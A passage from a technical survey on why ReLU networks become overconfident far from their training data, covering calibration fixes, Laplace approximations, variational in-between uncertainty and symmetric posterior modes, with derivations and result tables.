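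$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(cx)}}{\sum_{l}e^{f_l(cx)}}=1 .$$

As $c$ grows, the point $cx$ travels outwards along a straight ray. The ray can't leave a region and come back to it later, because by convexity the stretch between the two visits would lie inside the region too. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on $V$ and $a$ are constant, and each logit is a straight line in $c$:

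$$f_k(cx)=c\,v_k^\top x+a_k .$$

Let $k^*$ be the class with the steepest line. A tie for steepest requires $x$ to be at right angles to the difference between two rows, and such inputs fill no volume because the rows differ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{k^*}(cx)}$ gives

$$p_{k^*}(cx)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}\exp\bigl(-c\,(v_{k^*}-v_l)^\top x+a_l-a_{k^*}\bigr)} .$$

Each $(v_{k^*}-v_l)^\top x$ is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

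The proof uses neither the training data nor the loss, so the result holds for any training method unless it produces identical rows. Hein and colleagues say it is an open question how training could enforce that. The theorem doesn't establish how large $c$ has to be.

### Why temperature scaling cannot cure it

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for an overconfident classifier. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. They choose $T$ to minimize the negative log-likelihood on held-out examples, without changing the network's weights. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order.

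Consider a two-class network with a single input, trained only on examples between $-1$ and $1$. Its logit is $f(x)=2x$, which two ReLU units can produce as $2\max(0,x)-2\max(0,-x)$.

| Input $x$ | Confidence, $T=1$ | Confidence, $T=2$ | Confidence, $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.73 |
| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 | 0.88 |

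With a temperature of $T=2$, the logit is $x$ instead of $2x$, so the network reaches each level of confidence at twice the distance, but its confidence still approaches 1 as $x$ grows. A temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at $x=5$ to 0.73, but also lowers it to 0.55 at $x=1$, where the training data support a firmer answer. No single temperature can lower confidence far from the data while preserving it nearby. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs stays the same.

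Averaging the probabilities of several ReLU networks lowers the limiting confidence only where the networks predict different classes. Far along a ray, each network puts almost all its probability on one class, so the average probability of each class tends to the share of networks that predict it. If they all predict the same class, the averaged confidence also tends to 1.

### Single networks that return to uniform

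A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from all the examples every term is close to zero. All the logits are then nearly equal, and the softmax gives nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

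$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients. With two classes, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=10$, the confidence is at most 0.51 from a distance of 2.5 onwards. An RBF network trained in the usual way is a point estimate too. The fault therefore comes from logits that grow with distance, and a single solution need not have it.

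Deep networks can get the same guarantee from an added part. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, train a small second network to estimate the probability $q(x)$ that an input is of the familiar kind. The combined prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y\mid x)+\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)\frac1K .$$

The second network's output weights are constrained to be negative. The ReLU values in its last hidden layer are never negative and generally grow as the input moves outward along a ray, so the network's output falls towards minus infinity. Then $q(x)$ tends to 0 and the predicted probability of each of the $K$ classes tends to $1/K$. On CIFAR-10, the combined classifier was 94.99 per cent accurate, compared with 95.01 per cent for an ordinary one. Similar guarantees exist for Bayesian networks, and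 even a Gaussian distribution around one solution can limit the confidence.

### Noise images and foreign datasets

Classifiers don't in practice receive photographs whose pixel values have been multiplied by a million, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images. They trained networks on one dataset and tested them on others, as well as on noise images. They made the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast.

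Their remedy adds low confidence on noise to the training objective. With $Z$ a noise image, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(y_i,f(x_i)\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_Z\Bigl[\max_k\log p_k(Z)\Bigr],$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and the second term is the log confidence on noise. Half the images in each training batch were noise. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) goes further. Before each update it searches around the noise image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, for the version with the highest confidence, and lowers the confidence there.

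The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Other photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

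The ordinary network was much too confident on noise, where the right confidence would be 0.1. But it was less confident on noise than on familiar photographs, and networks trained on three other datasets were also less confident on noise than on familiar images. The one trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on noise. The rise towards certainty that the theorem describes doesn't appear in these averages, but it does appear when someone searches for it, as in the last row of the table.

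CEDA and ACET left the test error on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, at 8.87 and 8.44 per cent against 8.87 for ordinary training. Both scored perfectly on plain noise, but they had trained on noise of the same kind, so their lower confidence on house numbers is better evidence that the training carries over to other unfamiliar images. It did not carry over to CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10.

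Neither method removes the limit in the theorem. The researchers multiplied random noise by larger and larger factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with both. Meinke and colleagues later retrained ACET with real photographs in place of noise and tested it with stronger attacks. The AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 was 0.993 on unaltered images. It fell to 0.046 when an adversary changed each pixel of the house numbers by at most 1 per cent of the pixel range.

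### Inputs that never go to infinity

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. This limits how far the theorem applies to images, but a network can still be overconfident within that range. After scaling up their noise images, Hein and colleagues moved the pixel values back into the permitted range. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of the resulting images, compared with 3.4 per cent for the network trained with ACET.

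*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives a stronger reason for doubt. They tested networks on eight image and text datasets, with unfamiliar inputs such as sketches, rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved closer to the best constant answer, which is the one that minimizes the training loss when the network ignores its input. For a classifier, this is the overall frequency of each class, which is usually a cautious prediction. Regression networks that estimated their own noise variance also gave higher estimates on less familiar inputs. Adversarial inputs were an exception.

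Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the network's internal signals. Training makes each layer respond mainly to a few directions that familiar inputs share. Unfamiliar inputs align less with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein's proof keeps the direction of $x$ and increases its length. Kang's inputs mostly point in new directions but have similar lengths, and the slope of the logits along a new direction may be tiny. If the slope in the worked example were 0.01 instead of 2, the input would have to be 200 times as large to reach the same confidence. Kang and colleagues don't yet know which unfamiliar inputs have this effect or how reliable it is.

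Reverting to a constant also helps only if the constant leads to a safe decision. In one test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. A network trained to predict the points for each choice abstained more often as the images became stranger, because guessing blindly among ten classes loses 3.5 points on average. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

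Many unfamiliar inputs lie close to the training data, where a guarantee about inputs infinitely far away does not help. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, Meinke and colleagues distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from it with an AUROC of 0.777 using an ordinary classifier and 0.766 using their own.

### Normalization and transformers

The theorem requires the network to be affine in each region, and many current networks aren't. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every value leaves the result unchanged, so normalization stops the growth along a ray. Smooth alternatives to ReLU such as GELU, common in transformers, don't stop it, because they are nearly linear for large inputs.

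Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study regression networks trained to convergence in the limit of infinite width. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the outputs grow without bound. With one normalization layer anywhere in the network, the output averaged over random initializations has a finite bound for every training set. The bound depends on the training process, because no single bound covers every weight setting that minimizes the training loss. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training set, adding one normalization layer raised the share of variance explained from 0.31 to 0.50.

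Whether a transformer's output stays bounded depends on where the signal is normalized. Each block adds its output to a running signal, so an unbounded part of the input can pass through even if every block normalizes its input. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) finds that normalizing only each block's input can amplify differences between inputs without limit. But a standard transformer also normalizes the signal before the output layer, and *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that this bounds the output for all inputs.

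Such a bound can still allow near-certainty. Without its learned scale and shift, layer normalization produces a vector of length at most $\sqrt d$, which is 27.7 for $d=768$. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by 27.7, which corresponds to a confidence of about $1-10^{-12}$. A standard transformer's confidence therefore need not tend to 1 far from the data, but the proof doesn't show that it returns to $1/K$ either. A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so "far away" can't mean an input of larger magnitude.

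Bounded outputs can also be wrong. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to continue a polynomial from examples in the prompt, with coefficients between $-1$ and $1$. When they tested the transformers on straight lines with coefficients from a range ten times as wide, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 27, and the predictions levelled off at fixed values. A transformer trained without the final normalization did not have this limit on its predictions, but its error still rose sharply.

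### Overconfidence near the data

A network can also be overconfident on inputs much like its training examples, and this has a separate cause. Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly. Let $m_i>0$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other class, and multiply the weights and constants of the last layer by $c$. The training loss becomes

$$\sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-c\,m_i}\bigr),$$

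which keeps falling as $c$ grows. The likelihood therefore has no maximum at any finite weights. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove the same for any number of classes: on a dataset without errors, scaling the logits up always lowers the loss. Once a network makes no mistakes on its training set, training can still improve the likelihood by raising the confidence.

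Inflated logits then increase the loss on new examples. Suppose that 90 per cent of predictions on a test set are right and that every logit is $2$ or $-2$. The confidence is 0.88 and the average negative log-likelihood is 0.327. If training triples the logits, the accuracy stays the same, but the confidence rises to 0.998 and the negative log-likelihood to 0.602. Because every logit has grown by the same factor, temperature scaling can fully correct the overconfidence. A temperature of 2.73 brings the confidence to 0.9 and the negative log-likelihood to 0.325.

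A Gaussian prior also limits the growth. The weight-decay penalty rises with the square of $c$, while each further increase in $c$ reduces the loss by less, so the MAP estimate stays finite where the maximum-likelihood estimate would not. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. In one of their training runs, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the test negative log-likelihood got worse. Their 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165 on CIFAR-100, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.013.

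Newer image classifiers are often underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, classified 86.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly but was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. An older transformer, with 81.8 per cent accuracy, had an ECE of 0.038. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes miscalibration as significant, usually in the form of overconfidence. Language models are fairly well calibrated after initial training, according to work that Mattei and Loureiro cite, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make their calibration worse.

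Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on corrupted photographs. Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six network designs that Hekler and colleagues tested. The newer networks were underconfident on clean photographs, so this shift partly corrected their error, and their ECE fell as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, so nothing offset the shift. At the highest severity, the ECE of one newer network, EVA, was 0.034 higher with scaling than without it.

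## How much is repaired by uncertainty around one solution?

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number for every input. A Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained solution, in effect divides each logit by a number that depends on the input and can grow with distance from the training data. This is a single-mode approximation, which describes the posterior around one peak and ignores any others, so it needs only one trained network.

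### From curvature to a Gaussian

The Laplace approximation builds this Gaussian from the curvature of the posterior at the MAP solution $\hat w$. Let $L(w)=\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)+\log p(w)$. At the peak the gradient of $L$ is zero, so an expansion to second order leaves

$$L(w)\approx L(\hat w)-\tfrac12(w-\hat w)^\top A\,(w-\hat w),\qquad A=-\nabla^2L(\hat w).$$

Exponentiating gives, up to a constant, a Gaussian density with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\Sigma=A^{-1}$. A sharp peak produces a narrow Gaussian and a flat peak a wide one. With the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay, whose variance is $\tau^2$, this becomes

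$$\Sigma=\Bigl(H+\frac{1}{\tau^2}I\Bigr)^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood. Along a direction in which $H$ has curvature $h$, the variance is $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2h)$. Directions that the training data determine well have a large $h$ and a small variance. A direction that affects no training output has $h=0$ and keeps the full prior variance.

The exact curvature matrix often requires too much computation, and it may not be positive definite, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which requires only first derivatives and never has a negative eigenvalue.

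One way to predict from the Gaussian is to sample weights and average the resulting networks' predictions, but many of the sampled networks fit even the training data badly. The other is to treat the output as linear in the weights, $f(x;w)\approx f(x;\hat w)+g(x)^\top(w-\hat w)$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The output is then Gaussian, with mean $f(x;\hat w)$ and variance $g(x)^\top\Sigma\,g(x)$. The second method usually works much better, even though it adds another approximation.

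A network with a million weights would need a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. The last-layer Laplace approximation avoids this by fixing the earlier layers at their MAP values. In a two-class version of ResNet-152, a common image classifier, the last layer has 2,048 weights, so the matrix is small enough to invert easily. With a thousand classes, the matrix would have about two million rows, so researchers approximate it by a product of smaller ones.

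### The softened logit

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked out what this does to a two-class classifier. Let $\phi$ be the values in the last hidden layer for input $x$, so that the logit is $w^\top\phi$. If $w$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logit is Gaussian with mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. The predicted probability is the average of the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ over this Gaussian. That average has no closed form, but the logistic function is close to $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, whose average does. Converting the result back gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with

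$$z=\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}}.$$

The numerator is the MAP logit and the denominator is at least 1, so uncertainty about the weights always moves the probability towards one half. The same formula applies to a Gaussian over all the layers, with the full network's logit and its variance $g^\top\Sigma g$ replacing the last-layer terms.

Since $z$ has the same sign as the MAP logit, the decision boundary does not move and accuracy stays the same. This is appealing if the classifier is already well trained, but the method can't correct any wrong answers. In the earlier example of networks A and B, a Gaussian around A could lower its confidence from 0.99, but the prediction would still be class 1, whereas averaging over both networks could change it. With more than two classes, however, each logit has its own variance and shrinks by its own factor, so the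 preferred class can change.

Now move the input outwards along a ray. As in the overconfidence theorem, the ray eventually stays in one region, where $\phi(cx)=cUx+b$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and vector $b$. The mean of the logit and its standard deviation then both grow in proportion to $c$, which cancels:

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}|z(cx)|=\frac{|\mu^\top Ux|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,(Ux)^\top\Sigma\,(Ux)}}\le\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

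where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. The inequality holds because $|\mu^\top Ux|$ is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|Ux\|$ and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|Ux\|^2$. The confidence therefore stays below 1 at any distance, and uncertainty in the last layer alone is enough. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers.

The bound can be very loose. With $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\lambda_{\min}=0.01$, it allows a $z$ of 32, which is practically certainty. It also applies to every Gaussian whose covariance has a positive smallest eigenvalue, including one unrelated to the posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues tried a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. Confidence far from the data levelled off below 1, as the theorem requires, but the predictions near the data lost their structure.

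### Caution far away and near the data

Take the classifier of the previous section, whose logit was $2x$, and give its single weight a Gaussian distribution with mean 2.

| Input $x$ | MAP | Variance 1 | Variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

A variance of 1 lowers the confidence only slightly at $x=1$, where there are training data, but the confidence far from the data still rises to 0.96. A variance of 9 lowers that limit to 0.74, but it also lowers the confidence at $x=1$ to 0.72, so the classifier gives almost the same confidence everywhere. With either variance, the most distant inputs still get the highest confidence, so ranking inputs by confidence would detect unfamiliar ones no better than before.

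With several weights, the ranking of inputs by confidence can change, because the variance depends on the input's direction. Suppose two features each have a weight with mean 2. Many training examples activate the first feature, and its weight has variance 0.1. Few activate the second, and its weight has variance 9. An input with features $(1,0)$ gets a confidence of 0.88, almost the same as under MAP. An input with features $(0,5)$ gets 0.74, compared with 0.99995 under MAP. The unfamiliar input now has the lower confidence, which no single temperature could achieve.

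### Results on images

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that raising the prior variance $\tau^2$ never raises the confidence, and that the prediction approaches the MAP prediction as $\tau^2$ goes to zero. In their experiments, they tuned $\tau^2$ after training instead of keeping the value implied by weight decay. They tuned it to give a high log probability to the right answers on held-out images and high entropy on images of random noise.

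They first trained each network on two classes that are hard to tell apart, then tested it on noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the last-layer method lowered the average confidence on noise from 0.989 to 0.506 and raised the AUROC for detecting the noise from 0.113 to 0.995. It also lowered the average confidence on the familiar photographs from 0.963 to 0.764, much as in the one-weight example.

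For networks with all the classes, they multiplied the noise by 2,000 and added ordinary unfamiliar images.

| Training set and unfamiliar images | Confidence, MAP | Confidence, last-layer Laplace | AUROC, MAP | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scaled noise | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, scaled noise | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
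| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.535 | 0.427 | 0.788 | 0.804 |

The last-layer method greatly improved the CIFAR-10 network's behavior on distant noise but barely helped the MNIST network. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the variances fitted for the MNIST network were too small. A Gaussian over all the layers lowered that network's confidence on noise to 0.556. On real photographs of house numbers, the last-layer method lowered confidence but hardly improved the AUROC.

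The method takes little computation. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for MAP and 151 for the slowest Gaussian over all the layers. But Gillis and Trappenberg point out that it ignores uncertainty about the learned features. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar image to the same $\phi$ as a familiar one, both images get the same $z$, however wide the Gaussian is.

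Uncertainty about the weights should matter more when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained on at most 5,000 images and averaged 500 samples from an approximate posterior. With 5,000 MNIST digits, the Bayesian network detected pictures of clothing by entropy with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.793 for an ordinary network. With CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the AUROCs for detecting house numbers were nearly equal, at 0.911 for the Bayesian network and 0.908 for the ordinary one. The epistemic term alone did worse, at 0.790. The large gain on digits may partly reflect better training, since the Bayesian network was also much more accurate when trained on 500 digits, at 92.6 per cent compared with 84.2.

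### Infinitely many features

A Gaussian over the weights still leaves the network somewhat confident far from the training data, because the logit's standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces this to the finite number of ReLU features. No more units switch on along a ray after it crosses the last boundary between linear regions, so the logit's variance grows only with the square of the distance.

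Their remedy adds a random function built from infinitely many ReLU features. With one input, place a feature $\max(0,x-t)$ at every position $t>0$ and give each a small independent random weight with mean zero. At a given $x$, only the features with $t<x$ are on, and together they contribute a variance of

$$s^2\int_0^x(x-t)^2\,dt=\frac{s^2x^3}{3},$$

where $s^2$ sets the scale. Mirror-image features cover negative inputs. The cubic term eventually dominates, so $z$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt c$ and tends to zero. Kristiadi and colleagues prove, using the same kind of approximation as above, that with $C$ classes every class probability tends to $1/C$. The added function has mean zero and almost no variance near the origin, where they centre the data, so a trained network needs no retraining.

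In the one-weight example with variance 1, adding this function with $s^2=0.3$ leaves the confidence at $x=1$ at 0.84. The confidence still rises to 0.90 at $x=10$ before falling to 0.72 at $x=100$ and 0.58 at $x=1{,}000$. Low confidence far from the data no longer requires a wide Gaussian near the data.

For the same reason, the cubic term does little for unfamiliar inputs at ordinary distances. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also placed features on the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training data than it does in pixel space. They measured a detector's false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95 per cent, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 the rate was 38.9 per cent with MAP, 29.8 with last-layer Laplace and 24.2 with the extension tuned on noise. A deep ensemble's rate was 51.0 per cent, so on this test a single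 well-tuned mode did better than several untuned ones. Tuning on noise made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. Tuning on small ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the training data, made it worse still, because a single scale for each layer can't give outliers a high variance and nearby familiar images a low one.

### Uncertainty between clusters

Unfamiliar inputs can also lie in a gap between groups of training examples. Whether a Gaussian gives uncertain predictions there depends on its correlations between weights, which two popular methods leave out.

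Variational inference chooses a distribution $q$ from a simple family to be as close as possible to the posterior. It maximizes

$$\sum_n\mathbb E_q\bigl[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\bigr]-\text{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

where the first term rewards fitting the data and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes departure from the prior. The mean-field version uses a factorised Gaussian, in which every weight has its own mean and variance and varies independently of the others. Monte Carlo dropout switches off hidden units at random during each prediction and averages many such predictions. Both methods make variations of one trained solution.

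Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points on a noisy sine wave. Mean-field error bars were about as narrow in the gap between the clusters as at the data. Error bars from the Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix and a linearised output widened in the gap, as did those from HMC.

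A small example shows why correlations matter. Put training examples at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, and let the network be

$$f(x)=w_1\max(0,x+1)+w_2\max(0,x)+w_3\max(0,x-1).$$

If the weights vary together as $(t,-2t,t)$, with $t$ standard Gaussian, their effects cancel at both examples. The output variance is then 0 at the examples and 1 at $x=0$, in the middle of the gap. If the weights vary independently with variances $v_1,v_2,v_3$, the output variance is $v_1$ at $x=0$ and $4v_1+v_2$ at the right-hand example, $x=1$, so it is always at least four times as large at that example as in the middle of the gap. A single Gaussian with correlated weights can be uncertain in the gap and certain at the examples, so the failure comes from treating the weights as independent, not from having only one mode.

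Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turn this into theorems for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Under dropout, if the inputs themselves stay on, the output variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[w_i]\max\bigl(0,a_i(x)\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ is its output weight and $b$ is the output constant. Every term is convex in $x$, so the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. For a factorised Gaussian over all the weights, take two points on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each end, it can't exceed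 0.14 there. No choice of prior or optimizer can get round either limit.

These limits disappear with two hidden layers, where Foong and colleagues prove that both families can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions. In practice, variational training did not find such solutions. Between the clusters, mean-field and dropout standard deviations were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from a distribution with the right uncertainty in the gap, optimizing the variational objective removed that uncertainty.

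These errors can mislead someone who uses uncertainty to decide which data to collect. Foong and colleagues started with five examples from a dataset on ship propulsion and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. As a reference, they used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that gives exact inference for an infinitely wide network. The table gives the root-mean-square test error, which would be about 1 for a model that always predicted the average.

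| Method | 1 hidden layer, chosen | 1 hidden layer, random | 4 hidden layers, chosen | 4 hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

In networks with one hidden layer, choosing examples by mean-field or dropout uncertainty worked far worse than choosing them at random. The mean-field network never picked examples from the clusters nearest the middle of the data.

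The earlier sine-wave study also used real regression datasets. It sorted the examples by one input variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On two datasets, MAP and mean-field networks did dozens or hundreds of nats worse than linearised Laplace. On three others MAP was competitive, so a gap in the inputs doesn't always make a point estimate fail. The Laplace networks were small, and they used a smooth activation function because ReLU caused problems with linearisation.

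### The size of the fitted variance

The Laplace approximation changes a prediction much only if the variance of the logit is large. The formula for $z$ requires a variance of 7.6 to halve a logit. Methods for choosing the prior variance aren't necessarily designed to produce such values. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* describes a common method, maximizing the approximate probability of the training data. Another method is to maximize the log probability of held-out examples. Both use only familiar inputs, and Kristiadi and colleagues found that the second tends to leave a network overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

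*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports no visible effect from applying last-layer Laplace to two networks that score sleep stages in rodents. On unfamiliar recordings, the average log predictive density was $-0.481$ for one network and $-0.423$ for the other, the same as the MAP values to the reported precision. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar recordings was also unchanged, at 0.72 and 0.75.

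This is probably because Sørensen and colleagues kept the prior variances they had selected for MAP training, about 0.00009 and 0.00028. The Laplace variance $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2h)$ cannot exceed $\tau^2$, so the variance of a logit is at most $\tau^2\|\phi\|^2$. If $\|\phi\|^2$ were 100, the larger prior variance would allow a logit variance of 0.028, which shrinks the logit by about 0.5%. Halving the logit would require a $\|\phi\|^2$ of about 27,000. The success on scaled noise therefore owed much to tuning $\tau^2$ for that purpose. Other single-mode methods in the sleep study also varied the earlier layers, and these did improve on MAP for unfamiliar recordings.

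## Why do neural network posteriors have many modes, and what is lost by keeping one?

Single-mode methods describe variations on one trained solution. A neural network's posterior usually has many other modes. Most of them are copies that make identical predictions, so leaving them out loses nothing, but omitting a mode that represents a different function can change both the prediction and its stated uncertainty.

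### Copies of one function

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so a layer of $n$ units has $n!$ equivalent arrangements. With tanh activations, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, because $\tanh(-a)=-\tanh(a)$. A layer of $n$ tanh units therefore has $n!\cdot2^n$ equivalent settings.

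For two units that makes eight. *Sparse Bayesian neural networks for regression* (2023) writes them out for the function

$$y=2\tanh(5x+5)+2\tanh(-5x+5).$$

Swapping the units reverses the order of the two terms. Flipping both signs gives $-2\tanh(-5x-5)-2\tanh(5x-5)$, which is the same curve with different weights. Together, these changes give the posterior over the network's seven weights and constants eight matching peaks. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives the count for a layer of 128 tanh units as $1.31\times10^{254}$.

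All the copies have the same likelihood and, under the usual Gaussian prior with one variance for every weight, the same prior density, so their peaks are equally high and equally wide. Wiese and colleagues prove that averaging over one complete set of non-equivalent settings gives the same predictions as averaging over the whole posterior, apart from borderline cases of negligible volume. They tested this on a network with three hidden layers of 16 tanh units, where a typical setting has about $2.6\times10^{54}$ equivalent copies. The range of functions they found had levelled off after 1,274 samples.

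Copies can make a good approximation look poor. Suppose the posterior consists of $K$ well-separated copies and an approximation matches one of them exactly. Its density there is $K$ times the posterior's, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior is $\log K$. This is 2.1 nats for two tanh units and 585 nats for 128, although the approximation's predictions match the posterior's exactly in both cases.

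ReLU units have a continuous scaling symmetry instead of the sign flip. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by any $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. Weight decay favours small weights, so it does distinguish between these settings. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that exactly one rescaling of a network minimizes the weight decay penalty. None of the small networks they trained with weight decay reached this minimum. Each could be rescaled to lower its training loss without changing its predictions, so the trained weights were not the MAP solution even among settings of the same function.

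### Different functions with the same fit

Two modes can also give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere, as a model with one weight shows. Let $f(x)=\sin(wx)$, and let every training input be a whole number. The weights $w=1$ and $w=1+2\pi$ give the same output at every training input, because the two values of $wx$ differ by a multiple of $2\pi$. At $x=0.5$, the outputs are 0.48 and $-0.48$.

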